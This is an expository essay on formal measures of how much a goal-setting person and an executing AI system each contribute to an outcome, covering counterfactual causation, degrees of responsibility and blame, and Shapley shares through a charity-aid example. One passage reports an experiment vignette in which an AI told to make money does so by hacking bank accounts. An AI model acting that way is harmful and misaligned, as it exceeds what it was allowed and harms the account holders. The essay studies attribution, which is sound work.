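# Formal measures of how much a person who sets a goal and an AI that carries it out each contribute to the outcome

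## The question and a worked case

People who produce a result together often want to know how much each of them contributed. Courts face this question when several firms pollute one river, and political scientists face it when a committee votes. It now also comes up between people and AI systems, usually when the person chooses a goal and the AI system works out how to achieve it and does so. How much of the result is due to each, and can the answer be a number? Here, the goal-setter is the party that chooses the goal, and the executor is the party that chooses and carries out the means. The goal-setter is usually a person and the executor an AI system, but the mathematics does not depend on this.

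This split is already routine in software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do, what counts as done) and execution (which files to change, what code to write), and credited each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Choosing what to build and choosing which command to run each count as one decision, so these percentages don't measure how much either choice contributed to the finished program.

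The wish for a better number comes from a worry about control. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, argue that human control can erode through many small transfers, each unremarkable by itself, and that avoiding this requires tracking the power people still have. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about military systems, where the losses may be too subtle for anyone to detect before humans have ceded authority. A human signature at the end of the process is weak evidence of whether people kept control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of delegation chains in which human experts lack meaningful control over outcomes and are present mainly to absorb liability. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility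 Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, similarly argue that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can mislead, since the human may have major functions and still contribute little. Users seem to distinguish doing the work from having control, since participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) made separate judgments about how much work an AI system should do and where authority over consequential decisions should stay.

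*From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) presents a scheme for reporting how AI takes part in mathematical research. Tian and Narayanan chose not to include a percentage split between human and machine, concluding that a percentage has no stable meaning until someone specifies what it measures. The split can differ depending on whether it measures hours spent, length of text, number of proof steps, originality or importance to the result. The contributions also depend on one another. For example, a human reduction may make an AI-generated lemma possible, and that lemma may make the rest of a human proof possible.

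### Contribution, power, responsibility and blame

A formal measure could capture at least four quantities, which people tend to mix up in everyday talk about who is "responsible." Contribution is how much of a particular outcome came from a party's choices. Power is what a party could bring about or prevent, whether or not it does. Causal responsibility is how much an outcome that happened depended on what a party did. Blame adds a judgement of the party, including its knowledge, intentions and duties.

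Having the power to cause an outcome is different from contributing to it. *Social Power and Social Causation* (Braham, 2008) lists writers, from Thomas Hobbes to the political scientist Robert Dahl, for whom having power over something is much like being able to cause it. But a locksmith who could open every door in the street contributes nothing to a burglary he takes no part in. It is also possible to contribute without having power. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) describes two firms that dump toxins into a river. The second firm can't kill the fish alone, and it can't prevent their deaths because the first firm's toxins are enough to kill them. However, the second firm's toxin would have been lethal together with just one of the first firm's toxins, and on Braham and van Hees's account this gives the second firm a share of the contribution.

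Causal responsibility also differs from the amount a party puts in. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern compare a candidate who wins an election 6–5 with one who wins 11–0. Each supporter puts in one vote in both elections. If one supporter had switched, the first candidate would have lost but the second would still have won, so each supporter is much less responsible for the 11–0 win. Douer and Meyer use "causal responsibility" differently, as another name for the actual human contribution to outcomes. They mainly want to separate it from role responsibility, the duties that come with a job. An operator can have a duty, and even the authority to override the machine, and still have little effect on what happens.

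Blame differs most from the other three. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner; one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the ten knows which. Only one marksman causes the death, but all ten each have a degree of blame of one tenth, because the definition takes account of what each man knew. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to a person, though they grant that moral questions need both. Authority matters too. Braham and van Hees imagine soldiers who wrongfully execute a prisoner on a junior officer's order while a senior officer, whom they would have obeyed, stands by in silence. Their measure gives the two officers equal causal shares, but they say the senior officer is more responsible because he had the authority to stop the execution. *Graded Causation and Moral Responsibility* (2024) takes up the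 ongoing dispute over whether moral responsibility should be proportionate to causal contribution at all.

Experiments show how far these judgements can diverge for a person and an AI system. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people about a user who asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party on separate scales from 0 to 100. As a cause, the AI system averaged 80.4 and the user 42.2. These figures add up to well over 100, so participants were not dividing a fixed total between the two. In a follow-up where the user also ordered the hacking, the user scored higher than the AI system both as a cause (82 against 62.2) and for blame (86.7 against 47.4). Yet participants saw no significant difference in how likely the loss would have been without one party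 or the other. Because the story involves a crime, the ratings surely reflect disapproval as much as causation. That is a reason to study contribution first in a case where nobody does anything wrong.

### A director, an AI system and 32 outcomes

A charity director has money for one of four regions: north, south, east or west. An AI system designs and runs the delivery, choosing from eight plans, such as mobile clinics, vouchers or visits by local health workers. The director is equally likely to pick any region, and the AI system is equally likely to pick any plan, whichever region the director picks. The outcome is the pair of region and plan, for example (north, plan 5). There are 4 × 8 = 32 such pairs, each with probability 1/32.

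No money reaches anyone unless the director names a region and the AI system picks a plan. Both normally act, so "nothing" is not one of the 32 outcomes, but it is available as an alternative for working out what would have happened without one of them.

The case is artificial. A real director has reasons for preferring a region, and a competent AI system would fit the plan to the region. Assuming independence is the biggest simplification, but it makes every fact known and every probability exact. If two measures then give different results, the difference must come from the measures rather than from an unclear detail of the case.

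### Structural causal models and interventions

Claims about what would have happened have to be derived from a model. A structural causal model consists of variables and equations that show how the variables depend on one another. Most writers on this question use the version from Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations*. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model. Every other variable has its own equation, which works like an assignment in a computer program, where the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the reverse.

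For the charity, let R be the region, P the plan and O the outcome. Let D and E be 1 if the director and the AI system act and 0 if they do not. Let U stand for whatever moves the director towards one region and V for whatever moves the AI system towards one plan. Here D, E, U and V are exogenous, and the equations are:

- R = U
- P = V
- O = (R, P) if D = 1 and E = 1; otherwise O = nothing

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of what would normally have determined it. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024), which applies such models to joint decisions by people and AI systems, uses do(X = x) to mean setting X to x. To compute the effect, one replaces the equation for X with the constant x and solves the other equations again. Suppose the outcome on some day is (north, plan 5). Under do(R = south), the outcome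 becomes (south, plan 5), because the equation for P does not contain R and the plan stays the same. If the AI system had tailored its plans to regions, the equation for P would contain R, and the plan might have changed as well.

In these equations, influence runs only from cause to effect. If a flood diverts the trucks to the west, that is an intervention on the outcome and does not change the director's choice of the north. Ordinary algebra has no such asymmetry, so the equations must be explicitly read in one direction.

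In Halpern and Pearl's introductory example, either lightning or an arsonist's match is enough to burn a forest. If lightning is set to zero, the equation for the fire reduces to "fire = match". The charity case differs because neither party is enough without the other. It therefore avoids the many puzzles about causation that arise when a backup cause could have produced the outcome alone.

Every answer from such a model is relative to that model, and someone has to choose which variables to include and which to leave in the background. Halpern and Pearl accept that two closely related models can give different answers about whether one event caused another. They count this as an advantage, because it moves the argument to which model better represents the world. The charity model could also include the trustees who drew up the list of four regions, or the company that trained the AI system.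 Leaving them out means taking their part for granted, and a critic may contest that choice.

### Entropy and mutual information

The structural model shows what depends on what. To say how much uncertainty a choice removes takes the theory that Shannon set out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in 1948. Its basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. If the values of X have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

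H(X) = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

Four equally likely regions give H(R) = 4 × ¼ × log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the region the director picked. Eight equally likely plans give H(P) = 3 bits. The 32 outcomes give H(O) = log₂ 32 = 5 bits. H(O) equals H(R) + H(P) because the two choices are independent. If knowing the region helped predict the plan, the total would be smaller.

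Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains about one variable after someone learns another. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018) explains it with Bob, who hears Alice's message over a noisy line and is still partly unsure what she sent. In the charity example, Bob might be a donor who learns only that the money went north. Eight plans remain possible, so H(O | R) = 3 bits.

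Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The donor started with 5 bits of uncertainty about the outcome and has 3 left after knowing the region, so the region and the outcome share I(R; O) = 5 − 3 = 2 bits. The region and the plan share zero bits. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* gives the general rule that mutual information is zero when two variables are independent, and also when one of them was never uncertain.

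Mutual information is symmetric, so the region carries as much information about the outcome as the outcome carries about the region. It can also be positive where there is no influence. If the director and the AI system both followed the same drought bulletin, knowing the region would help someone guess the plan, even though neither choice affected the other. An intervention that set the region by hand would reveal this, because the plan would not change. So a measure in bits can't be interpreted as a measure of contribution without a causal model.

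Another difference is that entropy and mutual information are averages over everything that might happen, whereas a structural model can analyze one actual outcome on a particular day. Halpern and Pearl ask whether one particular event caused another. Douer and Meyer want the average human contribution over future events, because a system's designer cannot wait for a particular accident. "How much did the director contribute?" can therefore be about Tuesday or about the average case, and the two answers may differ.

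### Five views

On the counterfactual view, a party contributed if the outcome would have been different had that party acted differently, and Chockler and Halpern turn this test into a graded score. The Shapley view, from cooperative game theory, gives each party its average added value over all the orders in which the parties could join. A third view measures power, meaning what each party could bring about, whatever the actual outcome. Power can be measured as the information a party's actions could carry into the future (empowerment) or as its chance of attaining the goals it might pursue (capability), and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two. The information view credits each party with the fraction of the outcome's entropy that its choices determine. Douer and Meyer develop a version for operators of automated systems, and *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*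 (2024) develops one for text that people write with AI. The fifth view is that a joint result often has no division to measure. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) denies that causation between particular events comes in degrees, while *Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2022) defends the graded notion.

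## Contribution as counterfactual dependence

The counterfactual view starts from lawyers' but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, notes that most recent definitions of causation between particular events use counterfactuals, an approach that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's work in 1973.

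The counterfactual test distinguishes making a difference from taking part. If a consultant attends every planning meeting but the same money would have gone to the same clinics anyway, the consultant put in effort but did not affect the outcome. The test also helps anyone who wants a different outcome next time, because they need to know which acts this one depended on. With an AI system, engineers can test the counterfactual by experiment. They can restore the starting conditions, give the system a different instruction and observe what it does.

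### Duplicate and backup causes

The but-for test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs. In Halpern and Pearl's forest-fire example, lightning and an arsonist's match can each start the fire alone. If both strike, removing either one still leaves a fire, so the test counts neither as a cause. Backup causes create a similar problem. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's aim was perfect, so the bottle would have broken without her throw. Almost everyone would still say that Suzy broke it.

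Halpern and Pearl's solution is to look for dependence under a contingency, meaning a setting of the other variables that may differ from the actual one. In their original definition, X = x is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X really had the value x, and the outcome really happened.
2. Under some contingency, (a) changing X to another value prevents the outcome, and (b) leaving X at x preserves it, even if any of the variables outside the contingency go back to their actual values.
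3. X contains nothing superfluous. This condition stops "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" from counting as the cause of a fire.

In the forest example, the fire depends on the lightning in the contingency where nobody drops a match, so the lightning is a cause. The match is a cause by the same reasoning.

The Suzy and Billy example needs a more detailed model. If the only variables are the two throws and the bottle, it has the same structure as the forest fire, and Billy's throw also counts as a cause. Halpern and Pearl add a variable for whether each rock hits. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. Suzy's throw meets the second condition because, in the contingency where Billy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks only if she throws. Billy's throw meets part (a) of that condition, since without Suzy's throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on his. It fails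 part (b) because his rock did not actually hit, and when the variable for his hit is set back to that actual value, the bottle survives even though he throws. His throw is therefore not a cause.

The definition has changed twice since 2001. In one troublesome case, A loads B's gun, B never fires, and C shoots the prisoner dead. The original definition made A's loading a cause of the death, because the death would depend on it if B had fired and C had not. The 2005 version excludes A's loading by requiring that the outcome still occur when only some of these hypothetical changes are made. Halpern's simpler 2015 version allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock does not hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. In the forest fire example, holding variables fixed this way does not make the fire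 depend on the lightning or the match alone, so the two together are one cause and each is part of it.

All three versions count every but-for cause as a cause, so they differ only over possible causes that fail the but-for test. Halpern admits he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and says the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

### Degree of responsibility and degree of blame

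So far, a party either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern instead give each party a score, called the degree of responsibility. The score is 0 if the party is not a cause. Otherwise it is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values have to change before the outcome depends on the party.

In the 6–5 election, each majority voter's vote already decides the result, so k = 0 and each of the six scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch before any one vote decides the result, so k = 5 and each voter scores 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter would score 1/501. People who voted for the loser score 0.

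Engineers can use the same score to measure redundancy. A component that scores 1 is a single point of failure. Chockler and Halpern treat a score of 1/3 as a sign that the system can survive two simultaneous failures.

The score assumes that everyone knows the facts. Degree of blame replaces them with what the party knew before acting. It is the expected degree of responsibility:

blame = Σ (probability of each situation) × (degree of responsibility in it)

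Suppose an AI system delivers aid and thinks it equally likely that it is working alone or that an identical system is doing the same job. Its degree of responsibility is 1 if it is alone and 1/2 if it is not, so its degree of blame is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 3/4. ("Blame" is the technical term even when the outcome is good.) The probabilities can also represent what a party should have known. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects has degree of blame 0 if a patient dies from them, but a lawyer could argue for using the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature.

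### One executor, two executors and a standby

In the charity case, the definition applies once D and E, the variables for whether the director and the AI system act, have their own equations, each of which can copy a background variable. If either party had not acted, no money would have arrived, so k = 0 for both. Both therefore score 1, which does not divide the delivery between them. Their choices also score 1 each, because with another region or another plan the outcome would not have been (north, plan 5).

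Now suppose two AI systems carry out the order at the same moment, and either one alone could complete it. The delivery depends on one system only if the other does not act. Removing the other system's action is one change, so each system scores 1/2. The director still scores 1, because neither system would have delivered anything without the order.

The case is harder when one AI system delivers the aid and another would have stepped in if it hadn't, as with Suzy and Billy. Chockler and Halpern's approach requires a variable for whether the standby delivers, and its actual value is "no". If that variable is held at "no" and the first system's act is removed, no aid arrives. Because the standby variable kept its actual value, the number of changes is zero, so the first system scores 1, while the standby scores 0.

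That result depends on an odd scenario in which the first system fails and the standby is ready but doesn't step in. Chockler and Halpern notice the problem and allow a modeller to exclude settings that contradict the story. With that scenario excluded, the first system is decisive only if we suppose that the standby was not ready. That is one change, so the score falls to 1/2. Their paper gives Suzy 1/2 in its introduction and 1 in the detailed example.

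Later definitions give 1/2 more directly. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) defines k as the size of the smallest set of variables in the contingency, whether or not their values change. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, by Alechina, Halpern and Logan, uses 1/k, where k counts both the variables that change and those held fixed. Under either definition, holding the standby variable fixed increases k and so lowers the degree of responsibility.

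| Who carries out the order | Director | First AI system | Second AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system | 1 | 1 | – |
| Two AI systems at once | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One, with a standby (counting only changed variables) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One, with a standby (counting fixed variables too) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

A score of 1/2 seems better for the standby case, since a standby is meant to make the outcome depend less on the first system. But the first system then gets the same score whether its twin worked alongside it or did nothing.

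When both parties fail to act, each scores lower for the failure than it would have for a success. Alechina and colleagues consider a plan that needs two tasks, neither of which anyone performs. Either omission alone would have made the plan fail, so the two together are the cause and each scores 1/2. Similarly, if the director names no region and the AI system would not have acted anyway, each is responsible to degree 1/2 for the missing aid, although each would have scored 1 for its arrival.

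### Changes in probability

Many acts make an outcome more likely without settling it. The probabilistic version of the but-for test compares two interventions. The total causal effect of setting X to x rather than x* on an outcome y is

P(y | do(X = x)) − P(y | do(X = x*))

If an intervention sets the region to north, the outcome (north, plan 5) has probability 1/8, because the AI system still has to pick plan 5. If it sets the region to south, the probability is 0, so the director's effect is 1/8. Setting the plan to 5 rather than 6 raises the probability from 0 to 1/4, so the AI system's effect is 1/4. The AI system's effect is larger only because the director had fewer options, which made the matching region more likely to be chosen. Once both choices have been made and recorded, the two effects are equal, because a different choice by either party would have lowered the probability of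 that outcome from 1 to 0.

In this version, the measured contribution also depends on how reliable the standby is. If the first system was certain to succeed and the standby would have succeeded with probability 0.9, the first system's act raised the probability of delivery by only 0.1.

Chockler and Halpern give an example in which the cost attributed to an action depends on whether it is assessed before or after the outcome is known. Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. Before anyone falls ill, the spraying costs the neighbour $30 on average. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that he would not have caught it without the spray. Joe's degree of blame is then 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

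Averaging over many contingencies can also replace the search for a single one that reveals a cause. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) describe a bank that checks credit only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. If she were a man, she would have failed the check, and if she had good credit, she would still have been rejected as a woman, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. Halpern's method holds fixed that she did not fail a credit check, and correctly identifies her gender as the cause. But it may have to search exponentially many sets of variables to find which ones to hold fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues sample these sets and average the results, which gives a graded score and works on much larger models. However, sampling can miss a rare contingency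 that would have revealed a real cause.

For parties that act repeatedly, Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, distinguish three kinds of causal responsibility:

- *Active*: the other parties could not have prevented the outcome, but this party could have.
- *Passive*: with everyone else's actions fixed, this party could have prevented the outcome.
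- *Contributive*: this party belongs to a group that brought about the outcome and could not have done so without it.

In the basic charity case, the director and the AI system both have passive and contributive responsibility for the delivery. Neither has active responsibility, because the other could have stopped the delivery.

Mu and Oren then measure the amount of each kind over histories, which are possible sequences of states and actions. One measure is the fraction of relevant histories that qualify, and another weights each history by its probability. In the charity case, the money goes north in 8 of the 32 possible histories, and all 32 are equally likely, so both measures give 1/4. If the director chose north half the time, the first measure would still give 1/4, but the second would give 1/2.

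Their remaining measure uses entropy, which here means the rate at which the number of qualifying histories grows as histories get longer. It can distinguish between tasks even when the probability of success approaches zero for both. An agent with a 50% chance of success at each step will eventually fail whether it has to succeed every time or only once in every hundred steps, so the probability measure has a limit of zero for both tasks. The entropy measure gives 0.5 for the strict task and just under 1 for the lenient one. Mu and Oren tested their measures on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose whether to cooperate, and found that the measures gave different results, so anyone using them must first decide which one suits the question.

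### A causal model for human–AI decisions

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* studies a common arrangement in which an AI system makes the easy decisions and passes the hard ones to a person. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin use four variables: the input, the AI system's output with its confidence level, the human reviewer's judgement, and the final decision. The AI system's output becomes the final decision unless its confidence is low, in which case the person sees both the input and the output before deciding. One of their case studies is essay grading with language models.

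They measure the blameworthiness of adopting this arrangement by comparing it with leaving every decision to people:

δ = max{0, P(wrong decision | AI with human review) − P(wrong decision | people only)}

If wrong grades rose from 4% to 7%, δ would be 0.03. A discount then reduces the figure to reflect the savings in cost.

For a particular mistake, they ask whether people alone would have avoided it. If so, the AI system and whoever designed the mechanism for flagging uncertain cases are responsible. If people would have made the same mistake, responsibility depends on whether the AI system asked for help. If it did, the human reviewer is responsible. If it did not, the AI system and the designer of the flagging mechanism are again responsible, even though asking would have changed nothing.

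That last rule deliberately departs from counterfactual dependence. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin criticize methods based on actual causes and Shapley-based blame for two reasons. First, these methods tend to blame whoever contributes most, so an AI system that grades nearly all the essays could get most of the blame because it did most of the work. Second, the methods use real-world probabilities, whereas a trustworthy AI system should ask for help whenever help might matter, even if it turns out not to. Both are good reasons not to treat a contribution score as a verdict of blame, but they don't show that the score measures contribution incorrectly. An AI system that should have asked for help, but whose asking would have made no difference, broke a reasonable rule without changing the grade.

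### Effects that pass through the executor

A director may do nothing except type "north" into a message, after which the AI system moves the money, hires the staff and books the trucks. The director's choice then affects the outcome only through what the AI system does. The director is still just as much a cause, and still scores 1, because if the director had typed "south" and the AI system had followed the instruction, the money would have gone south.

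How much of an effect travels through another agent is a separate question, and Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, answer it by comparing three worlds. Applied to the director's message, they are:

1. The director writes "south" and the AI system responds to that.
2. The director writes "north" and everything happens as it did.
3. The director writes "north", but the AI system acts as it would have acted in world 1.

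The effect that passes through the AI system is the difference in outcome between worlds 2 and 3. Here the money goes south in world 3, as in world 1, so all of the director's effect passes through the AI system.

Usually only part of an effect takes this route. Suppose the AI system adapts its plan to each region's needs. It used plan 5 in the north and reached 100 people. If the person had chosen the south, it would have used plan 2 and reached 160. Plan 2 would have reached 90 in the north, and plan 5 would have reached 120 in the south. The total effect of choosing the south instead of the north is +60. Changing only the AI system's plan gives −10, and changing only the region gives +20. These add up to 10 rather than 60 because plan 2 works well only in the south.

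Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove a formula whose parts add up to the total effect. It starts with the effect through the agents' responses (−10), then adds the effect of changing the surroundings once those responses are in place (160 − 90 = +70), for a total of +60. Starting with the surroundings would have given +20 and +40, so even an exact decomposition depends on the order of the changes.

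Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their 2023 method on simulated treatment of sepsis, in which an AI system recommends one of eight treatments at each step and a clinician can override it. They took failed treatments and looked for single alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. Even when the clinician trusted the AI system fairly strongly (0.6 on a scale where 1 means always following it), close to 40% of the AI system's alternative actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. This means a different recommendation would often have helped because of how the clinician would have reacted to it. When the clinician always followed the AI system, the effect through the clinician was zero, as it should be, but an older method that tracks paths through the causal graph still gave a positive figure.

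In one simulated case from the 2024 paper, a different treatment at step 10 would have given the patient an 82% chance of success. About 46% of that effect came from how the clinician and the AI system would have responded afterwards, and the rest came from the patient's condition. The paper suggests that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI system's responses should bear only 73.5% of the blame for the action. A director who could not have foreseen how an AI system would carry out an instruction could make the same argument.

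These methods need care when one agent only gives instructions. In another experiment, a language model told two simulated robots which objects to fetch and where to take them. When the researchers forced one robot to pick up the wrong object, the model changed its instructions. The model's share of the resulting effect was zero because it could not act on the world directly. That share describes how the effect of the robot's action spread, not how much the instructions contributed to the job. Treating it as their contribution would imply that giving instructions never contributes anything.

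Different causal models can fit the same recorded behaviour but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Triantafyllou and colleagues address this by assuming that the hidden random factors push each variable in a consistent direction along some ordering of its values. In a test where they knew the true model, assuming the wrong ordering could make the estimates much less accurate, although the sepsis results were fairly robust to the choice of ordering.

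### Scores that do not add up to a whole

The director and the AI system score 1 each, for a total of 2. The voters' scores total 6 in the 6–5 election and 11/6 in the 11–0 election. A critic can fairly object that anyone who asks how much of a result is due to each party wants shares of a whole, and that these scores are not shares.

Defenders can reply that causal contributions are not shares of a fixed total. None of the aid would have arrived if either the director or the AI system had been absent, so all of it depended on each of them. These two claims compare the actual world with different alternatives, so neither contribution reduces the other. The participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiment seem to have thought this way when they gave a user and an AI system causal ratings that added up to well over 100.

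Chockler and Halpern cite a principle of American tort law that one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. If Suzy and Billy together break a bottle worth $100 and Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. Courts must eventually decide who pays, but they can treat that as a separate question from who caused the damage.

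This reply answers the complaint about the total, but the score still does not measure the size of a contribution. The only voter in a 1–0 election scores 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although each of those winning voters could reasonably say that many others helped. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the score.

Their porch example has the same problem. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch, which can hold 999 pounds, collapses. Chockler and Halpern give each person a score of 1/2, but removing either load would have saved the porch, so by their own definition each should score 1. They also propose a version that weights each variable, but it does not help here because no other variable has to change, so there is no second weight to compare. If either load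 alone were enough to break the porch, the weighted scores would be 0.9 and 0.1.

For people working with AI systems, the most serious limitation is that the test scores careless and careful approval the same. If a manager signs every plan an AI system proposes without reading it, the manager still scores 1, as a careful reviewer would, because a refusal would have stopped the plan. The score is the same however unlikely that refusal was. A score of 1 therefore shows that the outcome depended on the signature, but not whether the manager's judgement influenced what the AI system did.

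## Contribution as a Shapley share of the joint result

Some decisions, such as how a charity divides a fixed bonus or a court divides a fixed sum of damages, need shares that add up to a whole. Giving each party a score of 1 doesn't determine those shares. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for such cases, now known as the Shapley value. The argument for using it is that someone will divide the money anyway, so people should first agree on the conditions a fair division must satisfy and then adopt the division that follows. Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies his conditions, so anyone who objects to the result has to say which condition they reject or which facts about the case are wrong.

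### The conditions and the formula

A coalition is any group of the parties, including the group with nobody in it. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is what its members would achieve if everyone else were absent. It can be a sum of money or a probability of success. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to what the full group achieves, minus whatever would have happened with nobody involved.
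- *Symmetry*: two parties that add the same value to every coalition get equal shares.
- *Nullity*: a party that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- *Linearity*, or additivity: if the parties work on two projects, each party's share of the total is the sum of its shares in the two.

To find the Shapley value, imagine that the parties join one at a time and that each receives the value it adds on joining. A party's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders. For party i in a group of n,

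φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every coalition S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Additivity is the hardest condition to defend, as Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) acknowledge in *It Pays to Brag?*, because the values of two projects may depend on each other. But the Shapley value can be justified without it. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, rely on a 1985 theorem by H. P. Young, which derives the Shapley value from efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity. Strong monotonicity means that if a party adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another, its share in the first must be at least as large. It is hard to deny that a measure of contribution should meet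 this condition, so Young's justification is the more persuasive one.

With two parties there are only two orders. If nothing happens when both are absent, the director's share is

v(D) + ½ [ v(D and E) − v(D) − v(E) ]

where D is the director and E the AI system. In words, each party gets what it would achieve alone plus half of what only the two together achieve.

### Shares for the director and the AI system

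Suppose the director favours the north, and let v be the probability that aid reaches it. In the basic case, neither party can succeed alone and together they always succeed, so each gets a Shapley share of 1/2. The shares would be the same if the director had studied the regions for a year, or if the AI system had compared eight million plans instead of eight.

Now suppose the director could have organised the delivery by hand with a 0.3 probability of success. The part that needs both of them falls to 0.7. The director's share is 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, and the AI system's is 0.35.

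Suppose also that, without instructions, the AI system would send the money to one of the four regions at random, so the money would reach the north with probability 0.25. The part that needs both then falls to 1 − 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.45. Each gets half of that part, so the director's share is 0.3 + 0.225 = 0.525 and the AI system's share is 0.25 + 0.225 = 0.475.

The actual delivery is the same in all three versions. The shares differ only because the assumptions differ about what would have happened in someone's absence.

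### What absence means

When a Shapley calculation leaves an AI agent out of a team, someone has to decide what replaces it, whereas in many games a player can leave without being replaced. In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) estimated Shapley values for teams of trained agents. They tried three substitutes for a missing agent: one that does nothing, one that acts at random, and one that copies the actions of a randomly chosen teammate.

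Replacement matters most for commercial AI systems, because a customer who loses one can usually buy another. If the replacement would have succeeded with probability 0.9, the director's share rises to 0.95 and the AI system's falls to 0.05.

| Without the AI system | Without the director | Director's share | AI system's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid arrives | No aid arrives | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The director succeeds with probability 0.3 | No aid arrives | 0.65 | 0.35 |
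| The director succeeds with probability 0.3 | The AI system guesses the region | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| A rival system succeeds with probability 0.9 | No aid arrives | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Replacement also makes the shares depend on the task's difficulty. The AI system keeps its half if the task is so hard that any substitute would fail, but its share is close to zero if the task is routine.

With a suitable substitute for the manager, the Shapley share can distinguish careful approval from careless approval, which the degree of responsibility could not do. Suppose a fifth of an AI system's plans are bad, and that without the manager somebody else would sign everything unread. The AI system would succeed 80% of the time without her. If she reads the plans and has every bad one fixed, she and the AI system always succeed, and her share is half of the extra 0.2, or 0.1. If she too signs everything unread,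 she adds nothing and her share is 0.

A planner's contribution is hard to measure by removing the planner, because the workers may then have nothing to do. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a training method for a team in which one agent plans and others carry out parts of the task. Each worker's credit is the difference between the team's accuracy reward with that worker and without it. The planner instead gets a fixed multiple of its workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. This is a reasonable way to train a planner, but it relies on an assumption about how planners contribute and doesn't measure what the team would do without one.

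Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, study bad outcomes and assume that everyone outside a coalition does whatever makes the outcome least likely. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. The coalition values are therefore:

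- Both cars refuse to brake: a crash is certain (1).
- Only the first refuses: the crash happens if the second fails to stop (0.6).
- Only the second refuses: the crash happens if the first fails to stop (0.2).
- Neither refuses: both have to fail (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12).

The first car's share is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is 0.24. The first car is more responsible because its braking would have been more likely to prevent the crash. The shares add up to 0.88 because there would still have been a 0.12 risk of a crash if both had braked. If both cars brake and crash anyway, both shares are 0.

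Mu and Najib's method allows for chance both in the world and in the agents' own choices. They also show how to compute stable strategies for agents that weigh their responsibility against their reward. A car could then consider the share of the blame it would bear before deciding whether to brake.

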